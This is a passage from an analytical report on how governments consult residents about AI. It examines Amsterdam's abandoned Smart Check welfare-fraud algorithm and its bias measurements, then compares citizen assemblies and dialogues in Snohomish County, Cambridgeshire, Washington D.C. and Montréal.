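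The reviewers would have to look beyond the official appeal records, which would omit families who did not know how to appeal. They would also need to agree with residents beforehand on what counts as a wrongful refusal. Otherwise, if the software had refused a household of hijras because it mistook them for fraudsters, the reviewers might count that refusal as correct.

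## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and its consultations on AI

Amsterdam had far more money and specialists than a town like Averley, and used them to turn general principles such as fairness and transparency into working rules for its welfare office. From 2019 to 2023 the city developed Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), software that flagged income support applications for closer investigation. Experts helped design it, welfare recipients advised the city to abandon it, and elected politicians eventually did. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

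### How Smart Check worked

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced. Investigations can delay payments, and more than half find nothing wrong. The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first reading. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

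Officials knew how badly such systems could go wrong. The Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The scandal brought down the government in 2021.

For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from different pieces of information, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 pieces of information, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality, age and postcodes. The software flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked the flag, a second investigated and a third decided whether to pay, according to *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list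 of government algorithms.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' technical audit, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two problems with these data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement, so the model could learn the prejudices of city staff.

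### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) advised the city on work and welfare, whether or not the city had asked. Its members, at most 15, were welfare recipients, other residents and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021 the Smart Check team told the council what the software was for, what data it used and how it would affect staff's work. The team also answered questions and asked for formal advice. The members remained unconvinced after two more meetings.

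In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council thought that using year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory and that processing so much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

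In its letter, the council estimated that around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the software would profile 97 honest applicants for every three dishonest ones. But caseworkers already read every application, so the city could reply that better software would spare some honest applicants an investigation. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients deal with the city, feared that the software's mistakes would be harder to correct because officials could "hide themselves behind digital walls".

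The city continued with Smart Check, but removed age and other variables that might discriminate, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought its members were too emotional about the benefits system and afraid of another scandal. He may have been right about how they would have responded, but their fear was reasonable, since welfare recipients would suffer most from another scandal.

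### Four measures of fairness

Two months after the council's advice, the city's analysts ran the first model on recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were mistaken. The analysts also had to decide how to measure fairness. The table compares four measures, using Lighthouse's figures for the first model. "Wrongly flagged" means an application was flagged but did not need investigating.

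| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The software treated foreigners worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose to use the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the predictions.

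The city's measure can also miss unequal treatment. The figures imply that 40% of the foreign applicants and 53% of the Dutch ones were blameless. If the software had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, the city's measure would have shown no bias, even though the software would have flagged 34% of the blameless foreign applicants and 26% of the blameless Dutch ones. The difference would be much smaller among ordinary applications, because far more of them are in order.

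Dutch law did not settle the choice. It requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, prepare them carefully and act without bias. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024) argue in *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* that these principles are relevant but do not specify which variables, type of model or measure of fairness officials should use. They want committees close to the practice to publish reasoned judgements on particular algorithms, which would gradually give the principles a more definite meaning. All three have a stake in this idea because they are connected with Algorithm Audit, an organisation that publishes such judgements.

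### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

On the city's chosen measure, the first model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The analysts tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case influences the model. They gave less weight to cases in which non-Western applicants had warranted investigation and more to cases in which they had not warranted it. The analysts did the opposite for Western applicants.

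In the city's tests, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, and the software appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the analysts had corrected only for nationality, and Lighthouse found that the reweighting made the software less fair to full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who was advising the city, warned that software could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women.

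The city then used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. By its own account the pilot lasted from April to August 2023, though Lighthouse dates it from June. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation, and the biases reversed:

| Who made the first selection | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Not Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
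| Reweighted model, in tests | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Some of this reversal may have been due to chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women and the software wrongly flagged 200 people, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 110 women and 90 men, which could easily happen in a fair system. If it wrongly flagged 400, chance would be a much less likely explanation. The city called its own analysis of bias inconclusive, so the analysis did not establish that the software was fair.

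Accounts of Smart Check's performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse found that it mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that needed one. Lighthouse's conclusion is better supported because Lighthouse published its analysis and the aggregate figures behind it, although the city itself ran the tests on the confidential records. Lighthouse also says that Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, which would have left no caseworker decisions on the same applications for comparison.

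Lighthouse thinks the city's cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applications. Raising it would have reduced the number of investigations, but might not have removed the bias. De Koning wanted about one more year to test and refine the software.

### The decision to stop

Amsterdam's elected city council first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that officials were informing councillors rather than consulting them. In November Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. The council discussed the evaluation in early 2024 and agreed with his decision that April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

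The city council had already abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024. In the official notice, the city government explained that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly and that officials were preparing a new one (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Meanwhile, the city would consult organisations that represented welfare recipients. The proposal came only weeks after Smart Check ended, but the timing does not show that the Participation Council's opposition was the reason. Welfare recipients lost a permanent body that could object to a project without waiting for an invitation.

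### Making the system fair or not building it

Most of the experts involved in Smart Check worked on making it fair. They chose variables, measured bias and wrote instructions to stop staff from trusting the software too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council commented on variables too, but it mainly asked whether the city should profile applicants at all. Its members were more worried about rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of them.

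The council's members were not defending the caseworkers either. When journalists asked Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, about discrimination in the existing system, she said the council had always maintained that it existed.

Some experts sided with the council. De Zwart called Smart Check "fundamentally a bad idea" and told the city in November 2023 that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He preferred software that would find people who are entitled to income support but have not applied. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on governments' use of risk-profiling algorithms (van Trigt, 2026).

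The pilot could test only part of the council's case. Evidence of bias supported the council's warning about discrimination. A fair and accurate pilot would have weakened that warning, but it would not have shown that catching a few more irregular applications justified profiling every applicant. IJmker thought politicians should decide whether it did, and worried that the city's many protocols had obscured the question.

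### What other residents said

In May 2023 the city invited 200 people from its survey panel to answer questions about its use of algorithms, and 99 finished. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* reports that 64% wanted a say in whether the city uses an algorithm, and 90% wanted to be able to contest a decision made with one. But 40% did not feel at all able to give the city their views. The respondents had all volunteered for the panel, so other residents may be less interested.

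Of the 99 respondents, 94% had never heard of the algorithm register, the city's main way of telling residents about its systems. The national register's entry on Smart Check could also mislead readers. It says the software is out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than the staff, a claim the city wrote before the pilot's results and did not correct when it last changed the entry in September 2025. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that entries in the Dutch register are still incomplete.

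The Technical University of Munich and the city made a broader attempt to map residents' values. *Discussing AI and Ethics with Local Communities* (Fontes and Jansen, 2025) describes an online survey with 331 complete responses and workshops with 30 people, mainly elderly residents and representatives of youth organisations. The survey asked about privacy, trade-offs and imaginary uses of AI. Workshop participants could revise their survey answers as they went along. They also worked out what data, benefits and safeguards would make three systems acceptable: air-quality monitoring, digital identity on public transport and video surveillance.

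Between 94% and 96% of survey respondents accepted air-quality sensors in public spaces, while most rejected facial recognition and surveillance in residential areas. They cared more about consent, transparency and whether they trusted whoever held the data than about whether a system was legal, which did not seem to reassure them much.

Workshop participants set several red lines, or uses they would not accept whatever the benefits. They rejected any use of biometric data, such as faces or fingerprints, in the systems they discussed. They also ruled out sensors in private or semi-private spaces, predictive systems for law enforcement, and paying people to accept a technology. They thought such payments could be discriminatory.

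These findings are useful for deciding what to ask next, but they do not establish what Amsterdam's residents want. Fontes and Jansen acknowledge that the survey sample did not fully represent the city, and 30 workshop participants could not either. None of the three systems was a welfare algorithm. Residents who rejected predictive policing might also have rejected Smart Check, or might have accepted it because a person made the final decision. The city could have learned more by asking a representative group, including welfare recipients, about Smart Check before building it.

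### The audit office's criticism

Fontes and Jansen, citing Amsterdam's audit office, write that participation has often come late in policymaking and has mainly served to consult people or legitimise decisions. The audit covered city policy in general, not just AI. Wagemakers and Hielkema (2022) report in *Rekenkamer kritisch* that officials chose not to involve residents in 261 of 414 proposals, and often wrote only that participation was "not applicable". The auditors acknowledged that participation might be better in practice than on paper, but they rarely found a clear account of its purpose or what residents contributed.

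Smart Check fits the criticism fairly well. The Participation Council heard about it two years after work began, when the city already had a design to defend. The council could change the variables but not stop the project. City staff later cited its "valuable input" in Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, but didn't mention there that the council had advised them to stop. The same guidelines describe a more promising approach, a citizen panel on image recognition in public spaces that has worked alongside the developers throughout the project. Members of such a panel can object earlier, but they still need some way to make the city act on their objections.

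In 2023 the audit office also examined the city's rules for algorithms. It found that they dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). The auditors wanted the city's executive itself to decide questions of fairness, and to discuss with the elected council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is unbiased. The executive accepted this in October, but said that a ban on algorithms was undesirable and unnecessary. Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check the following month because he could not get the certainty he wanted.

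### Lessons for the four positions

Supporters of expert principles can point out that Amsterdam found the bias because specialists looked for it. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare algorithm flagged vulnerable groups too often. Without testing for this, Amsterdam might have kept Smart Check for years. But experts' approval also helped the project continue after the people it would affect had objected, and the principles did not establish which kind of fairness the city should choose.

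The case is weaker evidence about whether a city should follow public opinion, because nobody asked a representative sample of residents about Smart Check. The Participation Council represented the people who would come under investigation. Other taxpayers might have wanted the software, especially if they believed the projected savings. A city that followed the majority could therefore have overruled the council too.

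Supporters of local control can take some encouragement from the outcome, because politicians close to the problem could switch the system off within months. But a local government also built the system and continued with it against the advice of local welfare recipients, so moving a decision to the city government does not by itself give affected residents control. The city was also not free to rewrite welfare policy. A spokesperson told the journalists that the national system creates distrust and obliges cities to punish people.

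The alderman treated non-discrimination as a condition the software had to meet, which is the important fact for supporters of a shared minimum. The council's advice had not stopped the project, but this requirement did. It did not settle whether a fair system would have been proportionate or how much evidence of fairness was enough.

It is also unclear how much the Participation Council influenced the final decision. Groot Wassink acted on a danger that the council had warned about, but de Zwart had given the same warning, and Groot Wassink also expected other parties to criticise him if he continued. To separate these influences, researchers would need to compare cities that gave affected residents a binding vote with cities that only asked for their advice. Researchers also cannot conclude from one failed pilot that every welfare algorithm would fail, particularly because a different cut-off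 might have changed the results.

Amsterdam went back to selecting cases by hand, although its own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, thought the city had avoided dealing with this bias by ending the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

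## Other city and regional rules made with residents

Amsterdam consulted its welfare recipients late and about a single system. Several other places have asked residents about AI in government more generally, or asked them while researchers were still designing a system. Residents' influence depends on who takes part, what they are asked, who informs them, what power their answer has and whether any rule changes afterwards.

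### Snohomish County, Washington

Over three weekends in May and June 2026, a civic assembly (another name for a citizens' assembly) in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, worked out how the county government should use AI. With more than 870,000 residents, the county is the largest place in the United States to have held such an assembly.

Snohomish County's council voted 3 to 1 for a residents' assembly on AI in July 2025, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* traces the idea partly to the public radio station's own reports on city officials who had used ChatGPT to write speeches, policies and replies to residents. Those reports came out about a month after the vote, which suggests that the idea also had other origins. Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, had been looking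 for places to use the method. Nate Nehring, a Republican councillor who backed the idea with his Democratic colleague Jared Mead, thought AI was a good subject because it was less polarising than others. Choosing a less polarising subject was a sensible way to start, but it also made agreement more likely.

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to local addresses and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. From those who replied, it drew by lot 40 people who together reflected the county's population. Members received $500 for about 40 hours' work, and the organisers provided childcare.

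National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* put the number of participants at 40, while KNKX puts it at 29. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* explains most of the difference. Civic Genius recruited 40 people, 32 came on the first day, and 29 helped write the final recommendations. The lottery had balanced a group of 40, so the 29 who finished may have resembled the county less closely.

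According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly*, members were asked how the county should use AI to make services more effective and efficient. That wording assumes the county will use AI. Hillary Moralez, a member, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to accept that this was not an option. Some members were surprised to learn how much AI the county already had, including cameras that read licence plates and a tool that suggests questions for emergency operators to ask callers.

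The speakers included university professors, leaders of AI companies and a former prime minister of Norway. Some had a commercial interest in government technology, including a city councillor who also works for Dell and the head of Civic Marketplace, a procurement company that later supported Barrett and Greene's favourable article about the assembly. No county employees spoke, although they would have to follow the rules, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Nehring and several members thought leaving them out was a mistake.

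Members voted anonymously on more than 50 recommendations, and 35 received the 80% they needed. These are some of them:

- The county should use AI only if it is the best solution to the problem. This was the only unanimous recommendation.
- The county should tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system.
- If an algorithm's result harms a resident, an employee should check it and the resident should be able to appeal.
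- The county should audit its AI systems, with the frequency depending on the risk.
- An oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees should supervise the county's use of AI.

With 29 people voting, a recommendation needed 24 votes, so any six members could block it. A proposal that AI should not replace a whole department or class of job got 79%, which would be 23 votes, one short. Recommendations with between 50% and 80% support still went into the final report, but with a weaker label.

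The members also argued about what error rate to allow. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit nearer 5%. In Averley, the low cut-off misclassifies 9% of applications, so it would meet the first limit but not the second. The high cut-off misclassifies 3.2% and would meet both. But investigating nobody would have the lowest error rate, so residents who choose such a limit need to know which errors it counts.

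Jessica Rhodes, another member, complained that the facilitators kept steering people away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who runs Civic Genius, replied that the group had to concentrate on what the county directly controls. But the county has some control over data centres. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, reported in late June that the council had paused data centre development for at least six months. There is no sign that the assembly caused the pause.

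Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* that the council recognised the assembly's work in July. This was less than the organisers had led residents to expect. In January, HeraldNet's editorial board had expected the council to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why. Mead told Sanford (2026), in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*, that the council probably couldn't adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away.

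The council does not appear to have turned any of the assembly's recommendations into rules yet. New America, a think tank, described the recommendations but no resulting policy when it announced a 2 November event about the assembly, with Mead and Nehring among the speakers. Five months is not long for a county to write an ordinance. American counties depend on their states for authority, so some proposals, such as giving residents legal recourse if their data leaks, may be beyond the county's powers.

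### Cambridgeshire

*AI in Local Government* (2026), by ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, describes a public dialogue held in Cambridgeshire, in the east of England, from November 2025 to May 2026. ai@cam, rather than a council, commissioned the dialogue, and the research agency Hopkins Van Mil ran it. For five days, 95 residents discussed AI online, and 29 of them then met for a workshop. In May, 26 returned for a second round, including three who had previously taken part only online. The organisers added these three to include more people from poorer groups, particularly people with experience of social housing.

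The organisers chose people who broadly reflected the population of the United Kingdom, not that of Cambridgeshire, so the results are harder to treat as the county's own values but may be more useful to councils elsewhere.

Residents first considered five imaginary uses of AI. They liked the idea of using cameras on bin lorries to find potholes, because it seemed to involve no moral or emotional judgement. They disliked AI phone lines, which many saw as a way to cut costs. They disagreed about software that predicts who might become homeless. ai@cam's *Public dialogue on AI in local government* reports a similar split over predicting which families need social care. Some residents thought such predictions might come true because officials acted on them, while others thought the predictions could get help to families earlier.

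At first, residents named few things that AI should never do. Many said that it should never make a final decision, but some groups narrowed this to decisions that directly affect people's lives. These groups were content to let software grade a pothole and send a repair team.

These discussions helped ai@cam set the criteria for choosing six projects, in which university researchers work with councils. According to ai@cam's *Cambridge launches AI Accelerator to help local government deploy AI* (2026), the British government is funding the programme, with up to £25,000 for each project. A workshop with 21 local authorities also shaped the programme, so residents' priorities competed with officials' from the start.

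The choice of projects shows the limits of the residents' influence. They had liked the pothole cameras. One project uses cameras on bin lorries, but to find illegally dumped rubbish, which many residents did not consider a major problem. Three of the six projects concern social housing, although some residents had said housing was too complex and consequential for AI. Most residents, however, were willing to consider AI in any service if it met their conditions.

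In May the residents questioned the researchers in person. One project, PRISM, combines data about buildings, climate and tenants to predict which council homes will need repairs. A resident with freezing rooms replied that her council already knew about her windows and had done nothing. Another asked how a council that was behind with repairs would manage extra ones. Residents also pointed out that a tool to help people bid for council housing would not create more homes. The tenants may well know more than the researchers about the facts behind these objections, such as whether missing data is what delays repairs.

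Many residents assumed that all AI worked like ChatGPT, made the same errors and used as much energy. Those who learned that a map-reading tool for planning offices was small and used little energy were reassured, but many still worried that it would eliminate the jobs in which young planners learn their trade.

The residents then drafted an ethical framework for AI in local government. They wanted councils to do the following, among other things:

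- ask whether AI is necessary at all, and first consider better ordinary software or more staff
- spend any savings on services and staff, and tell residents how on their council tax bills
- protect and create jobs, and retrain people whose work changes
- name a person who is responsible for each use of AI
- store data in the United Kingdom and prefer local developers
- measure and reduce the energy and water that AI uses
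- plan how to withdraw a system that fails.

The researchers had some influence over this framework too. Its four headings came from one of the six projects, and Hopkins Van Mil wrote the report. The report often attributes a view to "many" or "some" participants without giving numbers. Unlike in Snohomish, readers cannot tell whether 80% or 50% of the group supported a demand.

Some residents also wanted a binding charter that an incoming party could not change. They did not trust elected politicians to keep the rules, and they distrusted existing regulators, including those for water and energy. One suggested an independent body with power to enforce the rules, and another suggested a permanent committee of paid residents with no party allegiance, drawn from each district. A charter that later councils could not change would be hard to reconcile with local democracy, because it would give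 a few dozen people in 2026 more power than future voters. A national law could offer a similar guarantee, and voters could still change it through parliament.

No council has adopted the framework as its rules. Any effects will come first in the six projects, which ai@cam will continue to support while councils and researchers test them.

### Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C., chose its AI values before consulting the public. *AI Public Listening Session* (2024), by DC's AI Values Alignment Advisory Group, describes an order that Mayor Muriel Bowser signed in February 2024. The order set out six values: a clear benefit to residents, safety and equity, accountability, transparency, sustainability, and privacy and cybersecurity. It also created an advisory group to hold regular public sessions and check whether agencies' AI plans fit the values. DC's Office of the Chief Technology Officer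 held the first two sessions that September.

A session in July 2025 attracted more attention because the city used AI to collect people's comments. The tool, deliberation.io, came from a partnership that included the Governance Lab (GovLab) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. DC's Office of the Chief Technology Officer (2025) announced that Washington would be the first American city to use it. The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (2025) adds that other agencies would get the tool if the trial went well.

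In the agenda from DC's AI Values Alignment Advisory Group, half an hour of small-group discussion came before officials' remarks and 45 minutes of demonstrations, including one of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. People gave their views before they had heard most of the information. The discussion question was how they would like AI to "enhance" their experience of government services, which did not cover whether an agency should stop using AI.

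At a follow-up session that November, DC's AI Values Alignment Advisory Group allowed five minutes to review the July session and ten for a new question on deliberation.io. Officials had half an hour to present a handbook on buying AI and a plan for the city's workforce, and to answer questions about both. That gave residents little chance to change either document. The May 2026 session was for the business community, according to *AI Public Listening Session* (2026) from DC's Office of the Chief Technology Officer.

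Better software for collecting comments could help the city hear from more people, but it cannot make the city act on what they say. The mayor can remove the advisory group's public members at any time, and their terms end on 31 December 2026. Bowser did not run for re-election, so her successor will decide how much of this arrangement to keep.

### The Montréal Declaration

The best-known attempt to combine an expert text with public discussion began in Montréal in November 2017, when academics led by the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac at the Université de Montréal published a draft declaration on responsible AI. Its seven principles were well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. During 2018, more than 500 residents, experts and representatives of interested groups discussed the draft, some of them in public libraries. Many of the discussions used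 imaginary cases set in 2025, on subjects such as health, education, work, policing and smart cities.

The final Montréal Declaration, published in December 2018, has ten principles. Solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development are new, and knowledge no longer has its own principle. Other principles became more detailed. For example, privacy now includes a right to disconnect from digital devices in private life. Under the solidarity principle, AI should not replace people in work that depends on good human relationships. The sustainable development principle covers the energy data centres use, electronic waste and raw material extraction.

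The organisers presented these changes as a result of the consultation. That is plausible, since the new principles deal with everyday relationships and the environment, which residents in Cambridgeshire also raised years later. But the academics wrote the final text, and many of the participants were experts, so comparing the two versions doesn't show who was responsible for the 2018 changes.

The Declaration is not law, and individuals and organisations that sign it take on no duty that a court could enforce. Québec's 2021 privacy law requires public bodies and companies to tell people when software alone has made a decision about them. The Declaration may have helped prepare public opinion for this requirement, but European data protection law is a more obvious model.

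The Montréal Declaration had more influence on other statements of principle. Luciano Floridi's group used the Montréal principles as one of six sources for its own list of five, but worked from the version public in May 2018, before the final text added solidarity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development. Citing Floridi's list as evidence of the Declaration's contents therefore means relying on the experts' draft. Dilhac's research group also helped run public discussions in 2020 for UNESCO's Recommendation.

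A more recent experiment in Montréal tried to put residents' values into prompts, the instructions that people give a language model. In *Prompt Commons* (2025), Rashid Mushkani proposes a shared collection of prompts that a community writes and maintains. The pilot began with 443 prompts written by people, and software-generated variations brought the total to 3,317. On disputed questions of city policy, 24% of the model's answers were neutral when one person's prompt guided it, compared with about half when it used prompts from the shared collection.

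Mushkani also reports that harmful answers took about 30 hours to correct when anyone could edit the collection, and under six hours when some members could veto a prompt. These times came from a synthetic log of incidents, so they don't show how fast residents would act. The higher share of neutral answers came from real tests of a model, but residents may not always want neutral answers. A family facing eviction, for example, may prefer a city chatbot that takes a clear position on tenants' rights.

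### Residents' recommendations and the global principles

Residents in these places mostly endorsed the values in the usual principle sets, but were often much more specific about what a council should do. The table pairs each of the five most common principles from the 2019 review with a local version.

| Global principle | What residents asked for |
|---|---|
| Transparency | A plain notice when someone is dealing with AI (Snohomish); a public record of where councils use AI and what has gone wrong (Cambridgeshire) |
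| Fairness | Easy access to a person, and diverse teams to test for bias (Cambridgeshire) |
| Avoiding harm | More frequent audits of riskier systems (Snohomish); trials in low-risk services first (Cambridgeshire) |
| Responsibility | An employee who checks harmful results (Snohomish); a named person for each system (Cambridgeshire) |
| Privacy | Legal recourse after a data leak (Snohomish); storage within the country (Cambridgeshire) |

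Averley could write several of these rules into an ordinance almost unchanged. An official can check whether a welfare letter names the person responsible for the fraud score, but not whether the score is "accountable" in general. The local versions still leave hard choices open. A rule that an employee must check every harmful result does not specify how long the check should take, or whether the employee is really free to disagree with the software.

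Environmental limits came up in Snohomish, Cambridgeshire and Montréal, but few of the global lists in the 2019 review mentioned sustainability. The comparison is a little unfair because most of those lists appeared before large language models made the energy use of data centres a public issue. The OECD has since added sustainability to its principles. In Cambridgeshire, residents became more concerned about energy and water between November and May.

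The demand that councils use AI only where it is the best tool also has a global counterpart in UNESCO's Recommendation, which limits AI to what is necessary and proportionate for a legitimate aim. The residents' interest in who receives the savings seems newer. The global texts cover jobs and training but rarely address whether money saved by a planning office should go to front-line staff, better services or lower taxes. Cambridgeshire's residents thought it should go back into services and staff. For people who depend on a council, that may matter more than further provisions on transparency.

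Snohomish and Cambridgeshire could each adopt most of the other's framework, and Youngblood recommends the Snohomish results as a blueprint for other communities. The overlap is modest evidence against the idea that each city has its own values for AI, but both groups were small and answered similar questions. They had also listened to experts who knew the usual principles, so their agreement with those principles was not independent.

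The voting rule may also explain some of the resemblance. An 80% threshold removes disputed proposals, much as governments drop disputed passages when negotiating international texts. In Snohomish, the threshold kept the notice about AI and removed the limit on replacing staff. Averley's residents would probably also agree on notices and appeals by large majorities, but they would probably not reach 80% on any cut-off.

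### What limited residents' influence

The four processes differed most in how they chose people, and least in how little power they gave them.

| | Snohomish | Cambridgeshire | Washington, D.C. | Montréal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 29 people, from 40 drawn by lot | 95 people online, 29 and then 26 in workshops | People who came to public sessions | More than 500 residents, experts and others |
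| Question | How to use AI to improve services | What conditions AI in councils should meet | How AI could improve their experience of services | How to develop seven draft principles |
| Who informed them | Academics, companies and a former prime minister | Researchers, including project leaders | Mainly officials | Academics |
| Power of their answer | Advice to the county council | Advice on choosing and designing projects | Comments to an advisory group | Advice to the authors |
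| What changed | No known rule so far | Project criteria, but no council rules | No clear change | The Declaration, which is not binding |

A small group is a poor measure of public opinion. Even if Snohomish's 29 members had been a random sample, a 79% vote would be consistent with support of about 62% to 90% across the county. An assembly is meant to produce considered judgements rather than measure opinion, but a second group could reach different ones. Organisers could test this by running two assemblies with the same speakers and comparing the results, or by asking a large sample of residents about the recommendations afterwards.

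Snohomish and Cambridgeshire also could not include people who ignore every invitation. Letters, payment and childcare bring in people who would never attend a public hearing, and both places reached such people much better than an open evening meeting would have. But the people still missing may include those who distrust the government most, and in a welfare case they may also have the most to lose.

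The power to set the question probably mattered more than the number of participants. Participants in Snohomish and Washington were asked how government should use AI, which took for granted that it would. Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city without an invitation, so it was freer to object to an entire project. Officials have a reason to keep a question narrow, since 29 people cannot settle everything about AI in three weekends. But they could still include the option of not using a system, and let members add a subject if enough of them want to.

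Advisory status is easier to defend because few people would want 29 residents to make law for 870,000, and voters cannot remove assembly members as they can councillors. The weakness is that nobody has to answer the advice, but a council can fix this by promising a reasoned reply by a set date.

Cambridgeshire's organisers did the most to follow up, bringing residents back after six months to question the people building the systems. One participant was surprised that the organisers had listened, because in their experience the council often did not. The programme will end with a public showcase, where residents could ask which of their objections changed a project and whether any project stopped.

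Snohomish planned an outside evaluation by FIDE North America, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies. But FIDE also advised on the assembly's design, so it would partly be judging its own work. A more useful evaluation would follow each of the 35 recommendations for two or three years, recording whether the council adopted it, whether staff followed it, and whether residents who appealed an algorithm's result ever won.
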